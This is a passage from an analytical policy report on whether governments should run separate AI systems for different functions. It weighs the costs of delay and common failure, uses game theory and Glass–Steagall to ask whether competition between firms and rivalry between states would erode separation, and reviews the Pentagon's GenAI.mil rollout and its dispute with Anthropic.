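Suppose there are two crises a year, separation adds six hours to each response, and each hour of delay costs $50 million. The delay then costs 2 × 6 × $50 million = $600 million a year. Suppose also that a common failure would cost $100 billion and that an integrated system has a 1% chance of one each year.

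| Yearly chance with separate systems | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $700 million | $600 million | $100 million |
| 0.4% | $600 million | $600 million | 0 |
| 0.5% | $500 million | $600 million | −$100 million |

The result depends as much on the length of the delay as on the probabilities. If better channels cut the delay to one hour, separation would need to lower the chance of a common failure by only 0.1 percentage points to break even. If the delay lasted longer than ten hours, separation would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every common failure, because those failures cost only $1 billion a year on average.

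The table also leaves out the cost of running separate systems. In the earlier example with rented models, three systems from three vendors cost $105 million more than one integrated system over the life of a generation of models. If a generation lasts a year, this extra cost turns the $100 million net benefit in the first row into a $5 million loss. If it lasts two years, separation still has a net benefit of about $48 million a year.

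The level of separation affects delay and risk differently. Most of the delay comes from barriers between functions, which could be the same whether the offices use three copies of one model or three independent models. But three copies might lower the risk only to 0.5%, while independent models would lower it to 0.3%. A government that chose copies because they were cheap could then face the full delay and get too little protection.

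Treating every hour of delay as equally harmful is another simplification. On 11 September, help that arrived after nine minutes was too late, while a six-hour delay in a slow banking crisis might do no harm if it fell overnight. An assessor should therefore estimate the harm at several points in each scenario and leave out any delay after action could no longer help. The estimate should also allow for governments' willingness to pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance.

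### A probability nobody has measured

In the example, separation is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk to 0.3%, but not if it lowers it only to 0.5%. Nobody has measured either figure for government AI, and a government would learn its risk from experience very slowly. With a risk of 1% a year, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a common failure. With a risk of 0.3%, the chance is 97%. Ten years without a failure would therefore provide very little evidence about which risk it faces. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 0.3%, it would need about a thousand years without a failure. A hundred governments could accumulate that many years in a decade, but only if their systems failed independently, which is doubtful if many of them use the same few vendors.

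Recent outages could be mistaken for the missing example of a common failure across transport, banking and intelligence. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes faults that struck Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week in November 2026. The FAA's fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

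The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. An assessor should count these as separate failures, because treating them as a single event would exaggerate the risk of systems failing together and therefore the value of separating them.

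The NSA's outage suggests one way a real common failure could happen. The US director of national intelligence blamed the outage on urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after AI helped find security flaws in it, but the NSA said its network went down during routine maintenance. If several functions install the same faulty repair on the same day, they could fail together even if their AI models are independent.

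### Using exercises to get a better estimate

Exercises can supply part of the missing probability. A common failure requires a serious fault to start somewhere and then spread. Records of past incidents may give a rough idea of how often serious faults start, and an exercise can measure how often they spread.

Suppose serious faults start in 2% of years. If half of them spread across an integrated system's functions, the yearly chance of a common failure is 1%. With separate systems, the chance is 0.3% if 15% of faults spread between them and 0.5% if 25% do. Separation breaks even when 20% of faults spread, which gives a yearly chance of 0.4%. Separation could also make faults more common, since three systems give an attacker more places to start. If serious faults started in 3% of years, a spread of 15% would give a yearly chance of 0.45%, and separation would no longer be worthwhile.

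The exercise runs the same kinds of crisis with an integrated system and with separate ones, using the same models, tools and staff. A team shouldn't face the same scenario twice, because it would remember the answers. The organisers can write pairs of similar scenarios instead, and have half the teams start with each arrangement. They should record three things:

- **Time.** Note when the first useful information appears, when each function receives it, when someone sees the whole picture, when the responsible person gives authority and when the action takes effect. These times show which of the delays better forms or advance approval could shorten.
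- **Errors.** Count harmful actions as well as missed ones, such as freezing a hospital's account. Include a false report like the one about Flight 11, since a faster system may also be faster to act on a mistake.
- **Spread.** Plant a fault in one function, and record how many others it reaches, how long staff take to notice it and whether the unaffected functions can help with repairs. Use several kinds of fault, such as a stolen password and a hidden fault in a shared model.

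The number of runs needed depends on what the organisers want to measure. If response times typically vary by four hours from one run to the next, about nine runs of each arrangement give an 80% chance of detecting a six-hour difference, while a two-hour difference takes about 64 of each. Estimating a spread of around 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 runs. A government couldn't assemble senior officials that often, but it could run the planted faults hundreds of times in software, with AI systems on test data, and save its officials for a few exercises on judgement and authority.

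Published exercises show how to do the part of the estimate that involves people. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, more than 60 players with at least ten years' experience in national security took part in three simulations of escalation in Ukraine in March 2022. Both sides had similar options and incomplete information about each other's intentions. The simulations tested human decisions, not AI systems, but organisers could use the same format to compare integrated and separate systems.

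The assumptions behind an exercise can determine its result. Kenwick (2024), who took part in a war game on the invasion of Ukraine, observed in *Ukraine War Game Reflection* that policymakers' concerns at the time had shaped the scenario and largely determined the likely outcomes. Integration will look essential if every scenario depends on a fact in another function's files, while separation will look essential if every scenario contains a planted fault. Supporters of each arrangement should therefore write half of the scenarios, and the organisers should weight the results by how often such crises occur. The organisers should also check their predictions after a real crisis, as *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) did for games that had mostly concerned the defence of the Baltic states.

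An exercise is also of little use if nobody acts on its findings. In 1998 a White House official, Richard Clarke, ran one in which terrorists flew a plane loaded with explosives towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said that they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to engage, and that no mechanism existed for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear solution, three years before the September 11 attacks. Organisers should name someone to fix each problem they find, then rerun that part to check whether the delay has gone.

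## Judging whether competition between firms would undo the separation

A firm can accept the cost of separation and still abandon it because a rival does not bear the same cost. A company that keeps separate AI systems for sales, accounts and personnel may compete with one that runs all three on a single system. Likewise, an AI developer that refuses certain kinds of work competes with developers that accept them. Both choices affect governments, which buy from these developers and often copy how large companies organise their work.

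### A game with two firms

Let a be what a firm gains by integrating while its rival stays separate, and c what a firm loses by being the only one to stay separate. Each integrated system also causes an expected harm of h to each firm, whichever firm owns it. For example, an accident at one firm could frighten away both firms' customers. If both integrate, neither has an advantage over the other, and each is left with only the expected harm from the two systems.

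| | Second firm stays separate | Second firm integrates |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stays separate | 0 for each | −c − h for the first, a − h for the second |
| First firm integrates | a − h for the first, −c − h for the second | −2h for each |

Suppose that a is 5, c is 4 and h is 2, in millions a year (all the figures for this game are illustrative). If the rival stays separate, a firm that integrates earns 3 instead of 0. If the rival integrates, a firm loses 6 by staying separate but only 4 by integrating too. Each firm therefore integrates, no matter what it expects the other to do, and both lose 4 when they would have lost nothing by both staying separate. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

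A penalty of more than 3 for integrating reverses the result, because a firm no longer gains by integrating alone. A smaller penalty may do little good. At 2.5, one firm still gains 0.5 by integrating alone, and the other then does better to stay separate, so only one of the two integrates. At 1, both firms integrate and also incur the penalty. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a large customer that would cancel its contract if the firm integrated.

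### When separation lasts without a penalty

The outcome depends on how h compares with a and c.

| Size of the harm h | What the firms do | Example (a, c, h) |
|---|---|---|
| Below both a and c | Both integrate | 5, 4, 2 |
| Above both a and c | Both stay separate | 5, 4, 6 |
| Above a, below c | Both do the same, depending on what each expects | 3, 8, 4 |
| Above c, below a | One integrates and the other stays separate | 5, 2, 3 |

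In the third row, neither firm wants to integrate first, but neither wants to be left behind. A firm will integrate once it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(h − a) / (c − a)

which is 20% in the example. A rumour could therefore end a separation that both firms prefer. Inspections that reassure each firm about the other might be enough to preserve it, with no penalty at all. Reassurance would fail in the first row, where a firm gains most by integrating when it is sure its rival won't. An assessor therefore has to estimate a as well as c before recommending a remedy.

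A shared separation is more fragile when more firms have to keep to it. If each of ten firms independently has a 95% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

Firms also compete year after year, which can discourage them from integrating. Suppose that in the first example, a firm integrates, its rival follows a year later, and both then stay integrated. The first firm gains 3 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. Integrating therefore leaves the firm worse off if it values next year's money at more than about 43% of this year's, as nearly all firms do. If the rival took four years to notice, that threshold would rise to 81%. The reasoning fails if a firm can use its early lead to drive the rival out of business, or if it will go bankrupt this year without the extra income.

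### Harm that the firms leave out

The h in the game covers only harm to the two firms. Suppose each integrated system also causes an expected harm of 20 to outsiders, such as people whose records leak. When both firms integrate, they lose 8 between them and outsiders lose 40, but the firms count only their own 8. If the law made each firm pay for the harm its system did to outsiders, a firm that integrated alone would lose 17 instead of gaining 3. However, liability works only if a court can trace the harm and the firm can afford to pay, which is least likely after a catastrophe.

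The game also assumes that firms gain only at each other's expense. Where economies of scope are large, both may save money by integrating. If each keeps a saving of 3 when both integrate, and h is only 1, each ends up 1 better off. The firms then have no reason to seek an agreement, and outsiders still lose 40. Talks between companies, which can solve a prisoner's dilemma, can't be expected to resolve this conflict between the companies and the public.

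### How much a firm gives up by staying separate

The degree of scope economies, S, gives a first estimate of the pressure. The table applies values of S from the earlier worked examples to a company that spends 100 a year, including 10 on an integrated AI system, and makes a profit of 5. It assumes that the company can't raise its prices.

| Separation | S | Extra cost | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
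| Three copies of a rented model | 0.12 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Three rented models from three vendors | 0.27 | 2.7 | 54% |
| Three models that the company trains independently | 1.25 | 12.5 | All of it, and a loss of 7.5 |

Competition would therefore put the most pressure on the most protective levels of separation. The pressure also grows as AI takes over more of the work. If AI made up 30 of the 100, even three copies would cost 72% of the profit. These figures leave out sales lost through slower service, so they give a minimum for c unless specialised models are cheaper or better.

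A company may also want to reuse a system it has already bought. The OECD gives the example of a firm that adapts its customer service system for sales forecasting, compliance monitoring and internal documents. Each new use improves the return on the original investment, so a firm can end up with an integrated system that no one decided to build.

### Developers merging their products

AI developers have repeatedly replaced several products with one. Until 2024, the voice feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT used one model to transcribe speech, another to write the answer and a third to read it aloud. GPT-4o, introduced in May 2024, could do all three. In August 2025, GPT-5 combined OpenAI's quick models and its slower reasoning models in one system, with a router to choose between them. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models in 2024 and later distilled a larger set of specialist models into V3.2.

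Developers sometimes split products they had combined. Alibaba's Qwen3 combined quick answers and long reasoning in one model in April 2025. Three months later, the Qwen team went back to training a separate model for each because it wanted the best quality from both.

These mergers combined types of task, such as speech and writing, rather than functions. A government can still run three copies of a merged model, but it has less choice at the training level because fewer developers will offer it a model built for one domain.

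All-in-one office software is a more direct threat. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute its appeal to network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it or related products. Microsoft 365 connects a customer's mail, documents and meetings, which helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant, Copilot. Such an assistant is useful largely because it can read information from across a whole organisation, which access rules would prevent.

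The same paper describes an older economic explanation for integration. When a buyer and a supplier find it hard to write a contract specifying what each must provide, one has a strong incentive to buy the other. A similar difficulty arises between separate AI systems when their work does not fit on a fixed form. The more open discussion two functions need, the more their managers will want to join the systems, even if doing so saves little computing.

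### Company limits on military use

OpenAI's usage rules once banned "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company removed those words, saying that some national security work fitted its mission, but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks, with limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

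In 2018, after its staff protested against a military project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the list of forbidden uses in February 2025. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, and James Manyika, a senior executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI. That December, the Defense Department chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for staff.

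Both rules were voluntary, and each had kept a company's general models out of one function while the same models served many others. The order of events fits the game, since each company that accepted military work gave the others more to lose by refusing it.

The evidence that competition caused these reversals is still indirect. Google cited competition, but OpenAI did not, and both companies may have changed their minds about whether military work was wrong. Governments also press companies to drop such limits, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. Reversals get more news coverage than limits that companies keep, so we can't tell from a list of reversals how often voluntary limits fail.

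### Why some products stay separate

Cheap access to general models can help specialised firms survive. The OECD points out that a start-up selling financial analysis can add a chat feature without training a model, and a small lender can use outside models to judge borrowers with little conventional credit history. Renting a model lowers the size a firm must reach to compete. But this depends on affordable access on equal terms, which a developer that also sells financial analysis would have a reason to withhold.

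Many specialized AI products are general models behind a narrow interface. If a bank, an insurer and a tax adviser all rent the same model, they separate their functions only at the access or deployment level. The commercial success of these products is therefore good evidence that this lighter separation can survive competition, but it does little to show whether independent training can.

Large developers also sell specialised models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page advertises separate models for transcription, reasoning, programming, images and voice, and promotes the image model partly on its lower price. The range shows that Microsoft sees a market for these models, but not how well they sell or whether Microsoft will later merge them, as OpenAI merged its own.

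Customers can also make integration less profitable by refusing to buy. Samsung barred its staff from using tools such as ChatGPT on company devices in 2023 after engineers had pasted in confidential code. In March of that year, OpenAI had announced it would no longer train on data sent through its business interface unless the customer agreed. In the game, such customers lower *a* because a developer that pools their data loses their business.

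But these customers were asking for their data to be kept separate from other customers' data. A company can insist that no outsider learns from its records and still let one AI system read its sales, accounts and personnel files. Separation between a company's own functions needs its own support, perhaps from a bank's compliance staff or a personnel department that answers to privacy law.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

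In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code for MAI, its in-house family of models. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, writes that the code takes priority, followed by the policies of the organisation running the model and then the user's wishes. A model must let people interrupt, correct or shut it down, and must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

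Two provisions could support separation. Models with access to a computer system should have as few permissions as possible, and a message from another AI system carries no authority by default. A payments model that followed the second provision would not release money on the defence system's instruction alone. But Hennis's account does not require an organisation to use different models for different functions.

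The draft states what Microsoft intends, but competition has hardly tested it. It covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others that the company uses or hosts. Microsoft was not training models on it in September, and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that the company will train its models with the code after the consultation. Competition will test the code harder when a customer compares a Microsoft model that stopped a task because of a rule with a rival's model that completed it.

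Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Suleyman rejects talk of a race. But a revised agreement with OpenAI now lets Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, which adds a competitor and can speed up a race even if the company sincerely dislikes one.

An agreement between developers might relieve some of the pressure. In an interview reported in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman called on the leading developers to disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised independent evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as its employees. Evaluators with such access could quickly detect a developer breaking an agreement, which matters a good deal when firms compete year after year.

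The obstacles Suleyman listed were finding a neutral evaluator, defining its work, setting a start date and settling details with regulators. American competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. AI executives have suggested that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent. These proposals concern the safety and pace of AI development, so an evaluator would need a different brief to check whether customers were keeping their functions apart.

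### Glass–Steagall, a separation that lasted 66 years

The longest comparable test comes from American banking. The Glass–Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies issue shares and bonds. Investigators had found that banks sent depositors to their securities affiliates for advice, and that the affiliates then sold the depositors securities the affiliates wanted to get rid of. J.P. Morgan had to split, and its securities business became Morgan Stanley.

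The law restricted banks more than securities firms. Banks could not deal in most securities, but securities firms could offer close substitutes for the deposits they were barred from taking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*, inflation in the 1970s pushed market interest rates above the legal limit on what banks could pay depositors. Savers moved to money market funds, and companies borrowed by selling short-term debt to investors. Banks that could not follow their customers into these markets lost business, which corresponds to a large c. The limit on interest was a separate rule, so the separation caused only part of the loss.

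Banks then asked regulators for permission to do more. In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped banks from running what amounted to a mutual fund, but indicated that courts should respect a regulator's reasonable reading of the law. Regulators began writing detailed justifications for the activities they approved, and courts mostly upheld the approvals.

The widest gap was in Section 20, which barred a bank from affiliating with a firm "engaged principally" in securities. As the San Francisco Fed's *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and Financial Integration* explains, this wording allowed an affiliate to do some forbidden business if most of its business was permitted. The Federal Reserve authorised the first such affiliate in 1987. It initially limited forbidden business to between 5% and 10% of the affiliate's revenue, and raised the limit to 25% in 1996.

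A limit set as a share also allows more forbidden business as the permitted business grows. Under a 10% limit, an affiliate had to earn 900 from permitted securities, such as government bonds, to earn 100 from forbidden ones. Under a 25% limit, it needed only 300. A rule that let an AI system devote a small share of its work to another function would have the same weakness, since the amount allowed for that function would grow with the system's total work.

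By 1999 the Federal Reserve had approved applications involving at least 41 such affiliates. In 1998 the bank Citicorp had merged with Travelers, an insurance and securities group, under rules that gave them only a few years to sell the businesses a bank's owner could not keep. Before that deadline, Congress repealed the ban on common ownership in an act that President Clinton signed in November 1999. Mahon's *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)* recounts the act's history.

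Part of the separation survived. A bank that takes deposits still can't deal in most securities itself, but its owner may also own a securities firm, and other laws restrict transactions between the two. A separation between independent companies thus became a set of restrictions within one corporate group. The separation between AI systems could weaken in a similar way, from independent models to copies of one model and then to access rules, with each step looking like a modest adjustment.

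The magazine Financial History (2022) describes a determined campaign by large banks against the law in the 1980s and 1990s. It credits the separation with keeping trouble in one part of finance from spreading to others. After the stock market crash of 1987, for instance, the Federal Reserve could call on leading banks to lend to struggling securities firms. But the Congressional Research Service finds the record inconclusive. The Banking Act of 1933 also introduced deposit insurance, which may explain much of the later stability, and Canada's banks were more stable without a comparable separation.

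### What banks gained by integrating

If large economies of scope had driven the repeal, banks should have done well once they could combine the two businesses. The early results were uneven. The San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* reports that banking groups won a significant share of bond underwriting (selling new bonds for companies), but little of the more profitable stock underwriting. Underwriting stock required different research, client contacts and sales staff, so banks could reuse less of what they had. The revenue limit may also have held banks back, since the most active affiliates were already close to it.

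Later studies found savings in particular transactions. In *On the Benefits of Concurrent Lending and Underwriting* (2005), Steven Drucker and Manju Puri studied companies that borrowed from a financial firm while it was also selling their shares. These companies paid lower fees and got cheaper loans, especially if their credit was weak. This is a true economy of scope, because a lender that has already investigated a risky company can reuse what it learned.

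The benefits of combining activities were less clear for whole firms. In *Is There a Diversification Discount in Financial Conglomerates?* (2007), Luc Laeven and Ross Levine compared financial groups in 43 countries and found that investors valued those combining lending with other financial services at less than the same activities would have been worth in specialised firms. Any economies of scope were too small to outweigh the drawbacks, which may include difficulty supervising managers. In *The Dark Side of Diversification* (2006), Kevin Stiroh and Adrienne Rumble found that American groups gained from spreading their risks, but greater reliance on volatile business such as trading cancelled the gain.

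Citigroup, formed by the merger of Citicorp and Travelers, had given up most of its insurance business by 2005, though it kept its investment bank. Competition can evidently end a separation even when integrating turns out to save little. Firms act on the gain they expect and on the fear that a rival will get it first, so the separation may be gone before anyone has measured the true value of a. An assessor who finds that S is low for AI should therefore also ask what the managers believe S to be.

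### Why a voluntary separation is weaker

The 66 years that Glass–Steagall lasted are not evidence that a voluntary separation would last, because Glass–Steagall was law. No bank could lawfully abandon the separation on its own, and banks that wanted to do so had to persuade regulators, judges and eventually Congress, which took decades. A company bound only by its own policy can change it at any time. Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years, although one pledge can't show how long such commitments usually last.

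The law also applied to every large American bank at once, so none had to fear that another would integrate first. Under a voluntary separation, firms would have that assurance only if they could observe one another, which is difficult with AI. The merger of Citicorp and Travelers was public, but few outsiders would notice if a company gave its sales system permission to read personnel files.

One advantage of a voluntary separation is that the firm presumably saw some benefit in it. If the firm fears losing its customers' trust more than it fears its rivals, h is already above a and c, and no law is needed to maintain the separation. But changes in these values could undo it. A cheaper integrated product raises c, and a few years without an accident can lower the harm that managers expect, even if the real risk is the same.

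## Judging whether rivalry between states would undo the separation

Rivalry puts less financial pressure on states than on firms. In the earlier example with rented models, three vendors cost $105 million more than one integrated system. With the same degree of scope economies, using separate vendors would take 54% of a company's profit, but $105 million is only about 0.02% of an illustrative $500 billion military budget. States also rarely collapse because their offices are inefficient.

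A government may fear losing a war because a rival's systems work together better than its own at a critical moment. In the earlier game between two firms, a firm should integrate its systems once it sees a 20% chance that the other will. Raising the loss from being left behind from 8 to 80 lowers that threshold to about 1%. Between states, even a slight suspicion could therefore end a separation that both prefer.

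No court has the power over states that would ease that fear. A state that breaks a treaty faces only what other states are willing to do about it, whereas a court might order a firm that breaks an enforceable agreement to pay a fine or damages. Cheating is also hard to detect, because a government can connect its payments system to its defence system by changing a few permissions, which would not show up in satellite images as missile silos do.

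Firms also face pressure from rivals every day, while most states go for years without a major war. A state might keep a separation through decades of peace and drop it in the first week of fighting, so a long peacetime record is weak evidence that the separation would survive a war.

### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the standard model of such rivalry in *Racing to the precipice*. The model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, though they note that it also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

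Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

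Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s × e / μ. The cost is that its AI is more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

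s = μ / (e × n), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

Teams are less cautious when they have more rivals, because a team bears the blame for its own recklessness only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely. Enmity also reduces caution. A high μ increases it, because skill then helps a team much more than cutting corners does.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for each case.

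| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions. If all capabilities are public, the leading team can be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts precautions when the second team is close behind.

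Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity (e) is 0.5 and μ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When enmity and μ are both low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. It is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but few governments could arrange that.

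### Integration instead of speed

A state deciding whether to integrate its AI systems faces a similar choice, in which keeping them separate is the precaution. Some of the model's assumptions fit this choice badly, but most of the differences favour separation.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. But if a fault stops one state's defence planning, payments and benefits at once, that state suffers most and its rival may gain. The AI race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) is closer to this situation because the risk falls only on the side that ignores safety.

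A small change to the first model shows how much this matters. Take two states with μ and e both at 1 and no information about capability. Originally, winning is worth s more than losing, and the states settle where s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose that a disaster hurts only the winner and leaves the loser as well off as if it had won without a disaster. Winning is then worth s and losing is worth 1 − s, a difference of 2s − 1. The states settle where 2s − 1 = 0.5, so s = 0.75 and the chance of disaster halves to 25%.

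This reassurance does not extend to disasters that cross borders, such as a war started partly because an integrated system mistakes an exercise for an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the loss from coming second is large enough, competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Holding back gives a state little protection because it would suffer from its rival's disaster anyway.

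Unlike a race, integration also has no finishing line, so a state that finds its rival has integrated can follow. Connecting existing systems should take far less time than training new ones. A state could even build the connections in advance and leave them switched off. That would make it less afraid of being left behind, but its rival would have good reason to doubt that the separation was real.

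Finally, μ depends on how much integration adds to a state's power compared with what its troops, weapons, industry and computing contribute. If it adds little, the model predicts caution. The earlier evidence suggests integration helps little with routine work that fits on fixed forms and more in fast-moving crises. A general staff preparing for a surprise attack will therefore feel more pressure to integrate than one preparing for a long war.

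Some writers doubt that racing serves a state's interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as making speed the main priority, which includes refusing voluntary constraints, and argues that this doesn't serve even national self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both works concern whether and how AI is developed rather than how it is arranged within a government, so they support separation only indirectly.

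### General models at the Pentagon

The United States has moved quickly to give its military staff access to general models. The Defense Department opened its GenAI.mil portal with only Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. An official told Vincent that the aim was to deploy new abilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt".

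Officials' figures for the use of GenAI.mil do not quite agree. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave that total at the start of July. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 22 September a senior official still put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, about 500,000 of whom used the platform nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title. The officials may have counted users differently, or the one who spoke on 22 September may have repeated an old number. On any of these counts, far more people in the department use generative AI than in early 2025, when roughly 80,000 did, mostly with models the department had built itself.

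GenAI.mil is weaker evidence of integration than it appears from these numbers. Staff use it for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, so one platform serves several kinds of military work, but it does not run the country's payments or benefits. It also offers models from three suppliers, and the department says it wants to avoid dependence on any one vendor, which is part of what Forethought recommends.

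Secrecy rules divide the military's systems further. The department plans to put leading general models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which protect its most sensitive projects. Each network needs its own installation, so the department will pay for separate deployments of the same models. This shows that a state in intense competition will pay to keep systems apart when it fears leaks. But secrecy rules divide work by sensitivity rather than function, so a planner and a paymaster with the same clearance may well share a network.

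A shortage of computing capacity may also push the department towards narrower models. At the conference Harper covered, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the department lacks computing capacity and needs models of the right "size and scope and shape" for each use. Stanley also rejects calls to slow down AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. So an official can believe in the race and still want some specialised models if they save computing capacity.

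### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic came into dispute with the Pentagon when it tried to keep its general model out of particular military uses. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

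Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed with Anthropic.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. One official said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. The department also described Claude as a black box that the company might disable or alter during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an advocacy institute's defence of the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves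 control over lawful uses.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts disagreed.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

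On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

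According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

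Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. Such a limit can keep one company's model from being used for a particular purpose, but the government can still turn to a competitor. The separation was also weak from the start, because it existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no way to enforce it or check how the military used Claude.

The dispute is poor evidence, however, that states will refuse any separation. The Pentagon objected largely to an outside company having the last word. It had accepted the same two limits for some time without calling them a security risk. Its February agreement with OpenAI also limited surveillance and autonomous weapons, although Amodei reportedly dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater". A separation that the government designed and controlled itself would not raise this objection. The record also does not show that fear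 of a foreign rival caused the dispute. But in April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision, partly because it did not want judges to manage the supply of vital AI during an active conflict. Legal limits on a government may therefore become less dependable as rivalry intensifies.

The dispute also caused something close to a common failure. Anthropic had agreed in August 2025 to supply all three branches of government. Within days of the president's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the markets regulator began cutting off Claude. Civilian offices thus lost a tool they had used for other work because of a dispute over two military uses. Using models from several suppliers, rather than three separate copies of Claude, would have helped as long as each office could switch quickly.

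### What is known about China

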